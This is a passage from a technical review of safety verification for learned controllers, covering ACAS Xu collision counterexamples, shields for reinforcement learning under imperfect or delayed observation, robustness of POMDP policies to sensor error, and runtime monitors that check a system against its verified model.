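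These findings are consistent with the good results in earlier simulations, because a system can prevent many more collisions than it causes and still cause some. The rarer collisions are also hard to find with random tests. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude and found an average of 17 collisions per batch. None of these collisions involved an intruder slower than 927 feet per second, but the backward search found one with an intruder at 390 feet per second.

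They did prove the rounded system safe for part of the range, when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (at least 1,100 km/h). But the proof checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. If two aircraft fly head-on at 1,200 feet per second each, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet between checks. That is more than the full width of the collision zone, so they could pass through it undetected. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time.

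### Which assumption failed

In these collisions, the networks received the exact positions and speeds, along with the previous advisory, which is the only history they use. When the intruder flies straight, these inputs form a state with the Markov property, so hidden state did not cause the collisions. Good advisories in selected situations and good average results in simulation did not guarantee safety in every encounter.

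The result also depended on the speeds of the two aircraft. Bak and Tran found collisions when they let the speeds vary, but when they fixed them at 200 and 185 feet per second, their method proved the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute. In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer had proved safety guarantees for a similar but simpler system at the same fixed speeds.

It is less clear how much the compression contributes to the collisions. Bak and Tran did not run the original table through the same encounters, so some of the collisions might also occur with the table. For the first case, they suggest extending the range at which the system becomes active, which would require retraining the networks.

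Closed-loop proofs for such networks are possible. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) examines related networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. Its method checks whether a network's advisories stay within bounds that other researchers had proved safe for an unlimited time. Depending on the network, the method took 47 to 300 seconds to prove safety or list every counterexample.

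In real use, hidden state would add to ACAS Xu's other problems, since sensor noise, delayed responses and turning intruders would all make the networks' input insufficient to predict what happens next. Bak and Tran left these out on purpose, because a system meant to cope with them should at least be safe without them.

### What the results say about aircraft in service

Neither study examined a system in service. Bak and Tran tested neural networks that had been proposed as a compressed version of an early ACAS Xu prototype. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes the decision logic as a set of large lookup tables, and neural networks as one earlier proposal for shrinking them.

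A single collision refutes the claim that a given version of the software is safe throughout its intended range. To refute the same claim about an aircraft in service, someone would have to replay the encounter on the software that aircraft carries. Another collision would refute the claim however rare the encounter was, but a replay without one would show only that the software avoids a collision in that encounter.

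Probabilities are harder to transfer. The 0.551 for TaxiNet in the dark comes from a model with 15 combinations of position and heading, in which a single turn can move the aircraft into another distance class. It isn't an accident rate for a real aircraft, which would also have a pilot or some other means of stopping. Comparing 0.030 with 0.551 is more informative because the network, the controller and the model of the aircraft's movement are the same in both cases. The difference shows that lighting strongly affects the result in this model. To measure its effect on a taxiway, engineers would need recordings of whole trips, with the images in order and the true position at each step.

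## Simulation experiments on shields with imperfect or late observations

Several teams have built shields for agents that may misperceive the state or observe it late, and tested them in simulation. These shields usually reduce failures, but they get stuck more often, take much longer to compute, or both.

### A shield for every state that is still possible

The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* tracks the belief support, the set of states the agent could still be in. It allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, some policy can still avoid every bad state and reach the goal with probability 1. Suppose a robot is in one of two cells, one with a trap to the north and the other with a trap to the east. The shield blocks both moves, even if the robot is 99.9% likely to be in the first cell.

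Like other methods based on belief supports, the shield needs only a correct list of possible transitions and observations. If the specification only forbids bad states, the list may include transitions that never happen, but it must not omit any that can happen.

The researchers tested the shield on six grid tasks, such as reaching a door while evading a faster robot. The agents learned for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each episode can contain at most one violation, and the table gives the average number of violations across the six tasks.

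| Use of the shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, agents failed in 63% of the training episodes. Giving these agents the belief support as an extra input did not prevent violations. The zero failures with a shield match the theorem, but they don't test its main assumption, because the shield and the simulated tasks came from the same models. The shield also sped up learning, because episodes no longer ended in early crashes. In a maze with hidden traps, a robot moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while one choosing at random from the moves the shield permitted reached the exit after about 47.

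### Removing the shield after training

The paper's abstract says that agents "remain safe after initial learning in a shielded setting", so that engineers can eventually disable the shield. The table supports a weaker claim. Agents that lost the shield suddenly still committed 502 violations after learning, compared with 5 when the researchers faded the shield out by applying it with decreasing probability. The lower rate, about 0.1% of episodes, is well within a 1% limit, but it is a measured average and not a bound.

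In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) concluded that the shield has to stay on after training. They trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake tries to eat its own apples first or make the other crash. Both players can see the whole board. The strict shield blocked any move after which the probability of a collision within the next few steps would be above 0.01, even if the agent then played as safely as possible. Some shields also penalized the agent for every blocked move. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

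| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

When they played without a shield, all three agents trained with one did worse and collided more often than the agent trained without one. Könighofer and colleagues explain that a shielded agent never receives the penalty for a crash, so a blocked move can look as good to it as a safe one. Adding penalties for blocked moves solved only part of the problem. The researchers suspect that these penalties come too long before the possible collision for the agent to learn what makes a move dangerous.

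The experiments differed in several ways that could explain their opposite conclusions. On the grid tasks, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes, and the agents continued to learn after it was gone. The Snake agents did not continue learning after their shield was removed, and nobody tried fading it out. Rewards on the grid tasks were also so rare that unshielded agents often learned little, so even agents that lost their shield abruptly committed fewer violations than agents that never had one. In Snake, the unshielded agent was already good. The grid tasks hid part of the state, but the agents in the removal tests still received the belief support as an input. Neither team varied these factors one at a time.

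The results conflict less than the conclusions do, because removing the shield led to some violations in both experiments. The formal guarantee does not apply without the shield, however well the agent has learned.

### Sets of state estimates

Belief supports are of little help when a camera network can make any mistake, but conformal prediction produces smaller sets of possible states by accepting a chosen probability of error, such as 5%. It uses calibration images whose true states are known to calculate a cut-off that about 95% of the network's scores for the true states pass. For a new image, the set contains every state whose score passes the cut-off.

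The true state is then in the set with probability at least 0.95, provided that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Images drawn independently from the same distribution are exchangeable.

Scarbro and colleagues tested their conformal shield, which allows only actions permitted in every state in the predicted set, on a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for an aircraft on a taxiway. They placed the robot at random positions and collected 5,500 camera images, using 60% to train the network and 15% to calibrate the sets. There were 15 combinations of position and heading, as in the TaxiNet analyses. They used the network's results on separate test images to estimate how often each set appears in each true state. They then used PRISM to compute the probabilities that a run of up to 30 steps would fail, get stuck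 or be completed.

The baseline was a shield designed for perfect perception, which received the network's single best guess. It could never get stuck, because it allowed at least one action in every state. The conformal shield generally failed less often than the baseline. With a confidence level of 95%, it seldom got stuck and completed more runs than the baseline. With 99% or 99.5%, the sets were larger, and the states in them often had no allowed action in common. The robot then failed even less often, but it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the baseline.

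The 95% guarantee may not hold once the shield is in use, because the shield affects which images the camera takes. Suppose the set contains the true state for 99% of images taken near the centreline and 59% of those taken near the edge. If 90% of the calibration images come from near the centreline and 10% from near the edge, the average coverage is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95. If the shielded aircraft then spends half its time near the edge, the average falls to 0.79, although neither the network nor the sets have changed.

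Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration data come from an agent without a shield, and they leave the guarantee they wanted for each action to future work. They suggest collecting new data with the shielded agent, recalibrating and repeating. Each round would change the shield and therefore the data, and they have not studied whether the process would establish the guarantee. Their calculation also draws a new set at every step, based only on the current state, so it has the same independence assumption as the earlier TaxiNet models.

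### Ranges of error rates

Scarbro and Mangal estimate separate error rates for each true state. A new policy may bring an aircraft to the edge of the taxiway more often, but it does not change how often the camera misreads an aircraft that is there. The rates therefore stay valid when the policy or the shield changes, although a change in lighting can make them wrong.

Their method works as follows:

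1. For each true state, count how often the network gives each possible report, and calculate a confidence interval for each rate.
2. After every action and observation, calculate the lowest and highest probability that each state could now have, given the previous ranges and any error rates within the intervals. The resulting set of beliefs is called the envelope.
3. Permit a proposed action only if the original shield would allow it with probability at least β under every belief in the envelope.

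All the intervals have to be right at once. With 16 states and 16 possible reports, there are 256 rates, each with its own interval. If every interval has the same confidence level, that level must be about 99.98% to guarantee 95% confidence that all of them are right. Scarbro and Mangal note that this calculation is cautious, because errors in the intervals are usually related.

Calculating the exact set of possible beliefs soon takes too much computation, because the number of worst cases to track can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The experiments instead use linear programming, a fast optimisation method, to find a somewhat larger set. The shield may then block more actions, but it never permits an action that the exact set would rule out.

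Their numerical example has two states that never change. The probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor now gives a report that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state 1 is lowest when every uncertain value is as unfavourable as possible:

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.538.

The most favourable values give 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 27/31 ≈ 0.871. A shield with β = 0.6 blocks an action that is safe only in state 1. A shield that tracked a single belief, using the midpoint of each range, would calculate 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.727 and allow the action.

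The method also bounds the probability that the system stays safe for a whole run. At each step, the original shield would allow the chosen action with probability at least β. When the original shield would allow the action, the system stays in a set of safe states with probability at least γ. The system therefore stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ, provided that the true error rates lie within their intervals and every action comes from the shield.

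In all the tests, γ was 1, so the bound was βᴴ. The table compares this bound with the share of 200 simulated runs that did not fail, counting runs that got stuck as not having failed.

| β | TaxiNet, 20 steps: bound | TaxiNet: simulated | Obstacle, 25 steps: bound | Obstacle: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.039 | 0.565 | 0.017 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.122 | 0.745 | 0.072 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 0.358 | 0.660 | 0.277 | 0.94 |

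Even with β = 0.95, the guarantee for TaxiNet allows a failure probability of up to 0.64 over 20 steps. To guarantee at most 1% over the same 20 steps, β would have to be about 0.9995. The shield would then block nearly every action whose safety depends on the state, unless the sensor identified the state almost perfectly.

### Results on four tasks

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on four simulated tasks. TaxiNet has 16 states, including one for failure, and 16 observations with error rates estimated from real images. Obstacle, a grid with hidden traps, has 50 states but only three observations. CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, has 82 states and 82 observations. Refuel has 344 states and 29 observations, and the researchers hid from the robot whether it had crashed or run out of fuel.

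A neural controller proposed each action, and if the shield blocked it, a random permitted action replaced it. Under what the researchers call uniform perception, each run had its own error rates, drawn at random from the intervals. For each shield that uses β, they tried nine values and reported the one with the fewest failures. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed, followed by the percentage that got stuck.

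| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Belief support | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | Too expensive |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Sample of possible beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | Too expensive | Too expensive |

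On CartPole, a single observation almost identifies the state, so the choice of shield hardly matters. On TaxiNet, the support-based shield blocks nearly every action because it cannot guarantee success from any belief support.

This shield's 9% failure rate on TaxiNet is surprising, because its theorem guarantees no failures. The failures may have occurred because Scarbro and Mangal computed the shield from their best estimates of the error rates. If a misreading never appeared in the data, its estimated probability was zero, so the shield treated it as impossible even though the simulated camera could still make it.

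The envelope's advantage on TaxiNet is less certain than it appears in the table. Its 25.5% failure rate is for β = 0.90. At β = 0.95, which should be stricter, the envelope failed in 34% of runs and got stuck in 26.5%, compared with 35.5% and 15.5% for the single-belief shield. Each setting had only 200 runs, so choosing the best of nine results favours lucky ones. In a further TaxiNet test with error rates chosen to cause failures, the envelope's best result was 27% of runs failed and 19.5% stuck, compared with 29.5% and 0.5% for the single-belief shield.

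The evidence is stronger on Obstacle, where the envelope shield failed in 5.5% of runs and the single-belief shield in 16%, both at β = 0.95. But much of this difference arose because more runs got stuck and ended early with the envelope. Among runs that did not get stuck, 28% failed with the envelope and 34% with a single belief.

The ranking changes if β is chosen to maximise the number of runs completed safely. The single-belief shield then completed 63% of TaxiNet runs and the envelope shield 53%. On Obstacle, the figures were 42% and 31%. On Refuel, the shield that used only the latest observation completed the most runs, 97%, but it failed in the other 3%, so an operator with a 1% limit on failures would have to reject it. The single-belief shield completed 62% of Refuel runs and failed in 0.5%.

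The researchers also searched the intervals for error rates that would cause as many failures as possible. Wherever the envelope was feasible, they optimised the error rates against it and reused them for the other shields, so these are not the worst error rates for every shield. On TaxiNet, the lowest failure rates under this search were 27% for the envelope, 34.5% for the sample of beliefs and 37.5% for a single belief. On Obstacle, the single-belief shield even failed less often with these error rates than with random ones.

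Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the conformal shield, using images from the simulated wheeled robot. At 99.5% confidence, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. At 95%, it never got stuck but failed in 75%. The envelope shield's lowest failure rate was 32%, with 46% of runs stuck. The single-belief shield completed the most runs, at 38%. The conformal shield ignores earlier observations and treats all states in its set alike, which may explain why it blocked so many actions at high confidence. The comparison did not test exchangeability.

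### Late observations

An agent with delayed observations also needs a record of its own recent actions. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) presents shields that keep one. Suppose a car's latest speed reading is 10 metres per second and three steps old, and each step of braking or accelerating changes the speed by 1 metre per second. A shield that stores only the reading cannot determine whether the car has braked since then and is now travelling at 7 metres per second, or has accelerated and is travelling at 13.

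The shield still has no data on what other road users have done during the delay. It treats the situation as a game against them and permits an action only if the car can stay safe whatever they do. This requires an upper limit on the delay and limits on how others can move, but no probabilities.

The researchers tested the shields in the driving simulator CARLA with a deliberately reckless driver. In one scenario, two cars approached an intersection, and in the other, a car approached pedestrians at a crosswalk. Each step lasted half a second. The model behind the shields overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking to allow for differences between its coarse grid and the simulator's continuous motion. No cars collided in the intersection tests, and the car never violated the safety rule in the pedestrian tests, although rounding occasionally left the shield with no permitted action.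 The paper does not give the number of tests, so a failure rate is hard to estimate from these results.

Longer delays made the shields brake earlier and for longer. They also took much longer to compute:

| Delay | Intersection | Crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 13 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1 second | 48 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 1.5 seconds | 167 seconds | 119 seconds |

Each additional half-second of delay multiplied the computing time by about 3.5. If that continued, the intersection shield for a five-second delay would take about 12 days to compute. Cano Córdoba and colleagues compute the shields in advance, so this does not slow the car down.

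Delay also reduced performance in a separate grid test, where a robot collected treasures while avoiding a child who chased it. Over 2,000 steps, the average score fell from 42.5 without delay to 26.8 with a three-step delay, while the number of shield interventions rose from 91 to 122. The robot had to stay farther from where it had last observed the child.

### Dividing a shield into parts

The support-based shield needs no error rates, but large models can have too many supports to handle. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) therefore computes several smaller shields. In one example, it divides a grid into four quadrants. Each quadrant's model also includes the cells outside the quadrant that the robot can reach in one move, so the quadrant's shield can block a dangerous move across the border.

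While the robot runs, each shield receives the possible states in its own area, and the robot may take only actions that every shield allows. The robot then provably never enters a forbidden state, provided that the areas together cover all states and the model is correct about which transitions are possible. The robot can still get stuck. For example, if it might be in either of two quadrants, one shield may allow only a move to the left and the other only a move to the right.

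For each of three tasks, the table shows the largest version for which the researchers could compute a single shield and a larger version for which they could not.

| Task | States | Time for a single shield | Total time for the smaller shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 seconds | 1,504 seconds |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | Timed out | 1,605 seconds |
| Refuel, 10 × 10 | 1,201 | 816 seconds | 150 seconds |
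| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | Timed out | 860 seconds |
| Intercept, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 seconds | 450 seconds |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Timed out | 4,601 seconds |

Carr and colleagues say their method keeps agents safe in environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than other model-based approaches can handle. Measured by the number of states, the gains in this table are smaller, between 1.6 and 5 times.

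### Failing, getting stuck and computing cost

Scarbro and Mangal describe the choice between shields as a "three-way tradeoff" between safety, not getting stuck and computation. On TaxiNet, decisions took an average of 9.4 microseconds with a single belief, 21.2 milliseconds with a sample of beliefs and 83.1 milliseconds with the envelope. The envelope is fast enough for a system that decides once a second, but it was impractical for the 82 states of CartPole. Sampling was still feasible on Refuel, where it took 384 milliseconds per decision, but it gives no guarantee because the sample can miss the most dangerous belief.

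Engineers can also spread the computation over time. In Snake, Könighofer and colleagues calculate the risks at the next junction while the snake is on its way there. Calculating risks up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second in their measurements, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. They recommend the method only for agents that can safely wait if the calculation finishes late.

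Getting stuck matters less for a taxiing aircraft, which can stop and wait for help, than for one in flight. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck agent take another reading, stop or alert an operator, though their simulation ends when the agent gets stuck. The shields in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) avoid getting stuck by allowing the least risky actions when none meets the risk limit. Scarbro and colleagues reject rules of this kind because the least risky action can still be very dangerous, and they accept that an agent may get stuck. On Obstacle, the agent got stuck in about 80% of runs with the envelope, so the outcome of most runs would depend on such a fallback.

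According to Pranger and Könighofer, few reinforcement learning projects use shields, because existing tools do not fit the usual software and building a model takes expertise. Their Python library addresses the first problem, but users still have to supply a model for any environment outside its built-in examples. The experiments in this section largely avoided the second problem, because the shields in the grid and taxiing tasks used the same model of movement as the test simulation.

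## When the model of the hidden state is wrong

A proof based on a POMDP allows for partial observation, but it still assumes that the model contains the right hidden variables and that the sensors make errors at the modelled rates. In the two-door game, the failure probability more than tripled when the microphone was less accurate than modelled. Engineers can calculate how much error a policy tolerates, plan for many models at once, or check during use whether the model still fits. None of these methods reliably catches a variable that nobody thought of.

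### How much sensor error a policy tolerates

Robust planning usually starts from known ranges for the uncertain probabilities and looks for a policy that works throughout those ranges. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a finished finite-state controller and a limit on how much performance it may lose, then computes the largest deviation δ at which the controller still meets that limit. A deviation of δ means that all the observation probabilities may differ from their modelled values at the same time, each by up to δ.

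This calculation can be done by hand for the two-door game. If the microphone is wrong with probability e, a controller that waits for a lead of three growls opens the tiger's door with probability e³ / (e³ + (1 − e)³). This is about 0.005 for the modelled e = 0.15 and reaches 0.01 at e ≈ 0.178, so a 1% limit tolerates an error of about 0.028 in the modelled value of e. The engineer therefore only needs to know that the microphone is at least 82.2% accurate.

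Most controllers have no such formula, so Kraske and colleagues search for δ by bisection. The models within a small deviation are also within any larger one, so raising δ can only make the worst case worse or leave it unchanged. If the limit holds at δ = 0.5, it holds for every smaller deviation, and the search moves to 0.75; if it fails, the search moves to 0.25. 24 halvings are enough to reach their precision of 10⁻⁷.

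Each check must find the worst observation model within δ, and how hard this is depends on the kind of deviation the engineer wants to cover. A fixed deviation changes the observation probabilities for each state and action once, for the whole run, as a badly calibrated sensor might. A history-dependent deviation can change them at every step, depending on what the agent has done and observed.

Kraske and colleagues illustrate the difference between fixed and history-dependent deviations with a rover that has to decide whether to cross a sandy corridor. It can cross if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular. It measures size and then texture, and either reading can be wrong. Suppose the grains are large and angular, so the rover would get stuck. It will enter the sand if it reads "large" correctly and then "smooth" falsely, or "small" falsely and then "angular" correctly. A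 history-dependent deviation can make "smooth" more likely after "large" and "angular" more likely after "small", while a fixed deviation has to use the same texture probabilities after both. The rover's tolerance for a 10% loss is 0.1078 for fixed deviations and 0.1006 for history-dependent ones. In the two-door game the two tolerances are the same, because a wrong growl moves the controller towards the wrong door whatever is in its memory.

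The worst history-dependent deviation is easier to compute than the worst fixed one, even though there are more possibilities to consider. Kraske and colleagues prove that it only needs to depend on the controller's memory state, not on the full history. An algorithm can then find the worst probabilities separately for each pair of environment state and memory state, in polynomial time. With a fixed deviation, one probability affects many pairs, and a value that is bad for the agent in one may be good for it in another. No polynomial algorithm exists for this version unless P = NP, and the known method can take exponential time in the number of uncertain probabilities. But the history-dependent tolerance is never larger than the fixed one, so an engineer can use it as a conservative estimate.

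In experiments on a rock-sampling task with 6,273 states, the history-dependent calculation took about 6 minutes with no limit on the number of steps, while the fixed calculation took about 3.5 hours to cover only 35 steps. The fixed calculation ran out of memory on a version of the two-door game with just 14 states.

Tolerances varied widely between tasks. In the two-door game with its usual rewards, a deviation of 0.0031, or about a third of a percentage point, can reduce the reward by 5%. On a rock-sampling task with a 5 × 5 grid and three rocks, the same loss takes a deviation of 0.14, and even the worst possible sensor lowers the reward by only 35%. In a model of cancer screening, the policy achieves 98.53 quality-adjusted life years, and no error in the test can reduce that by more than about 48, partly because the model puts the probability of a cancer that would be fatal without treatment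 at only 0.12%.

The most useful case study compares two policies for inspecting manufactured parts. One is designed for a machine that is 99% accurate, and the other for a machine that is about 90% accurate. Each accepts about one in 100 defective parts when used with the machine it was designed for. The policy designed for the less accurate machine tolerates much more measurement error, so policies with the same computed error rate can differ greatly in how much they depend on the sensor model.

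A tolerance is only useful if someone can show that the real deviation is smaller. TaxiNet misread the heading far more often in the dark than in bright light, so a tolerance of a few percentage points around the bright-light model would not cover its error rates in the dark. Kraske and colleagues also assume that the transition probabilities are right and that no new observations appear, so a reading with probability zero in some state of the model keeps probability zero for every δ. In the TaxiNet data, none of the 2,101 images with the aircraft pointing left was reported as "right". If the true rate were one in a thousand, a sample of that size would still contain no such error about 12% of the time, and the analysis would treat the error as impossible.

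### Planning for a set of models

A tolerance covers small errors around one model. It helps little when a robot knows that a rock is blocking its path but not where, because the models for different rock positions differ by more than small errors. A hidden-model POMDP represents this uncertainty as a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transition probabilities or rewards. One of them is the true environment, but the agent does not know which. The planner looks for the controller whose worst result across these models is best, which requires no estimate of how likely each model is.

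Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) describes a method by Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues that repeats two steps:

1. Find the model in which the current controller does worst.
2. Adjust the controller's probabilities slightly in the direction that improves its result in that model.

For step 1, the method uses PAYNT, which exploits similarities between the models instead of checking each one separately. It can handle more than 100,000 models. In the example with the rock, a controller with only two memory states was close to optimal. In environments outside the set, the learned controllers also did better than several methods for single POMDPs. However, the guarantee covers only the models in the set, and all the tests were simulations with discrete states.

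Lexpop trains a recurrent network and extracts a controller from it. Because improving a controller for one model can make it worse for another, Lexpop's robust extension keeps every worst-case model it has found. Hudák and colleagues train the network on all of these models, extract a controller, use PAYNT to find the model in which it performs worst, add that model to the collection and repeat the process.

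A hidden-model POMDP assumes that the same model holds for the whole run. Suppose a robot's steering may be wired backwards, and the robot will later have to turn away from a stairwell. If the wiring never changes, the robot can make a test turn in an open space, remember the result and never fall. If the fault can come and go at every step, the robot learns nothing about the next turn from the test, and no policy can guarantee that it will fall with probability less than 0.5.

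Researchers describe this as a game against "nature", which either picks a model once or picks again at every step. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) use "sticky" for a choice that nature has to keep, and Kraske and colleagues took their two kinds of deviation from that work. An engineer who assumes a sticky choice gets better policies, because the agent can learn which model it is in. But the proof no longer holds if a loose wire changes its connection after the test turn. A guarantee that allows for changes at every step also covers a constant fault, but it assumes that whatever the agent learns about the fault is useless. The interval shields in the previous section rely on this more cautious assumption about error rates.

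### Monitors that compare the system with its model

Engineers can also check for a mismatch while the system runs. Much of this work uses hybrid systems, models that combine a controller's discrete decisions with differential equations for physical motion. A proof about a hybrid system usually covers every run the model allows, without probabilities. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) point out that such a proof can't show whether the model is realistic, and they propose runtime monitoring to address this. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex derives the monitors from the verified model and proves them correct.

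ModelPlex turns the model into an arithmetic formula about the values before and after a step. If the formula is true, the model allows that step and the safety proof applies to it. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) explains this with a simplified car whose position p must stay positive. Its controller picks a velocity v at least once every T seconds, so the monitor checks that p + T·v > 0. With p = 3 metres and T = 0.5 seconds, the monitor accepts −5 metres per second and rejects −8. This controller monitor checks a decision before it takes effect, so a fallback controller can replace a bad one. A model monitor checks afterwards whether the car moved as the differential equations predict.

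Sensor error makes the comparison harder because the monitor never receives the true values. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, assume that each reading is within a known distance Δ of the true value. Their simplest monitor checks whether some pair of true values could explain two consecutive readings. In their example, an aircraft measures the constant speed of an intruder. With Δ = 0.1, two readings of that speed can differ by at most 0.2, so a larger jump triggers an alarm.

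A slow drift can pass this check at every step. For example, the monitor accepts the readings 0.50, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75 because no two neighbours differ by more than 0.1. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a version that tracks the range of speeds consistent with all readings so far. The first three readings leave only speeds between 0.55 and 0.60. The fourth requires at least 0.65, so no constant speed fits and the monitor raises an alarm. This version needs to store only the two ends of the range, not the whole history.

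Both versions depend on Δ, the limit on sensor error. Such a limit is reasonable for a speed sensor, but a camera network's estimate can be wrong by any amount, as when TaxiNet mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline. If Δ were large enough to include such errors, the monitor would accept almost any reading.

### Acting safely while ruling out models

An alarm shows that the current model is wrong but doesn't provide a better one. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. After each step, it discards the candidates that are inconsistent with what it observed. This removes restrictions, so the agent can act more freely as it learns. One version of the method prefers safe actions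 whose outcomes will rule out a candidate.

Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent never enters an unsafe state if one of the candidate models is accurate and there is always an action that is safe under all of them. The accurate model never conflicts with an observation, so it stays in the set and its restrictions always apply.

The test used a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. The factor changed between training episodes but not within them. Over 1,000 episodes the agent never crashed, while an earlier method that used a single model crashed 204 times. The candidates included the right factor, so the result confirms the theorem only for cases where its assumptions hold.

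The theorem no longer applies if the factor changes during an episode, because the agent may already have discarded the model that has just become accurate. Fulton and Platzer consider a car that crosses an intersection and then meets a pedestrian, and they restore all the candidate models when the second task begins. That works only if the agent can tell when the conditions change. If observations rule out every candidate, the basic algorithm as published would permit every action, because no restrictions are left, so a real system would need a fallback.

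### A neural car controller

Prebet and colleagues applied these tools to a neural network that controls a car on a single-lane highway. They proved that a car that follows certain rules never hits the car ahead, however long the trip. The proof allows the car's reaction time and braking power to vary within limits, but it assumes exact values for the positions and speeds of both cars.

A network trained in a public driving simulator crashed in 996 of 1,000 test runs in which the car ahead made an emergency stop, because such stops had been rare in its training. There were no crashes with either a monitor that replaced unsafe actions or a shield that picked the network's best safe action.

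The shield was meant to act only while the surroundings behaved as modelled. But the simulator departed from the model so often that a strict monitor would have switched the shield off in most situations. The researchers instead used a weaker check, which tests only whether the proof covers the current state, and they also had to widen its speed limits. Without the strict monitor, the proof does not fully apply to the simulator, so the absence of crashes in 1,000 runs is better read as a measurement. It is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true crash rate of up to about 0.3%.

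Some of the differences came from the simulator's approximations. In the ordinary traffic setting, an improved network had 181 simulated crashes that happened even if the car braked as hard as it could, which the proof rules out. These crashes disappeared when the simulator used smaller time steps. So when the simulator and the verified model disagree, the verified model is not always the less accurate one.

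### Testing recorded data for missing history

Engineers who have recordings from a system can test the Markov property before relying on a model. The test in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* trains two predictors. The forward predictor estimates the next state from the current state and action, and the backward predictor estimates the previous state and action from the current ones. If the current state and action contain everything useful for predicting the next state, the two predictors' errors are unrelated. The test multiplies these errors together and checks whether the average product is close to zero.

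The test uses randomly chosen wave-shaped functions of the data instead of the raw values, so it can detect nonlinear relationships too. Under the Markov property, the expected product of the two prediction errors is zero as long as one predictor is accurate, which makes the test less sensitive to mistakes in training the predictors.

A model of the two-door game lacks the Markov property if its state is only the latest growl. The errors are then related, so the test should reject the model, given enough data. The engineer can then add the previous observation and action to the state and test again. If the test still rejects the model after many additions, the paper recommends a POMDP or another model without the Markov property.

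Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass means only that the data did not reveal a dependence. If one run in 1,000 takes place in the dark, 500 recorded runs have a 61% chance of including none, and no test can find an effect that is absent from the data. The result also depends on the policy that gathered the data. If the delivery robot from an earlier section had turned left in every recorded run, the single state "corridor" would pass, but the model would still be wrong for a policy that turns right, towards the stairwell.

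The test also assumes that the data-gathering policy is fixed and depends only on the current state, and that the statistics of the process do not change over time. A sensor that wears out during recording violates the last assumption.

### Late alarms and unlisted variables

A monitor can detect only what reaches its sensors. If the camera misses the car ahead, the controller and its monitor both receive data showing an empty road, so accelerating is consistent with the model and the monitor allows it. A separate sensor can help if it does not fail under the same conditions. Mitsch and colleagues also prove a form of safety for robots that cannot see in every direction, but it covers only collisions for which the robot is responsible. It excludes, for instance, an obstacle running into the robot from behind.

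Even a monitor with perfect sensors can be too late. Suppose a proof assumes that a car can brake at 5 metres per second squared or more. At 20 metres per second, it then needs at most 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. On an icy road the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, so it needs about 67 metres. A model monitor could detect the weak braking almost at once, but if the car has kept only 40 metres from an obstacle, it is already about 27 metres short. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback can recover from a violation of the model, but only if it takes over when the violation starts, and a monitor can't detect the violation until it has a measurable physical effect.

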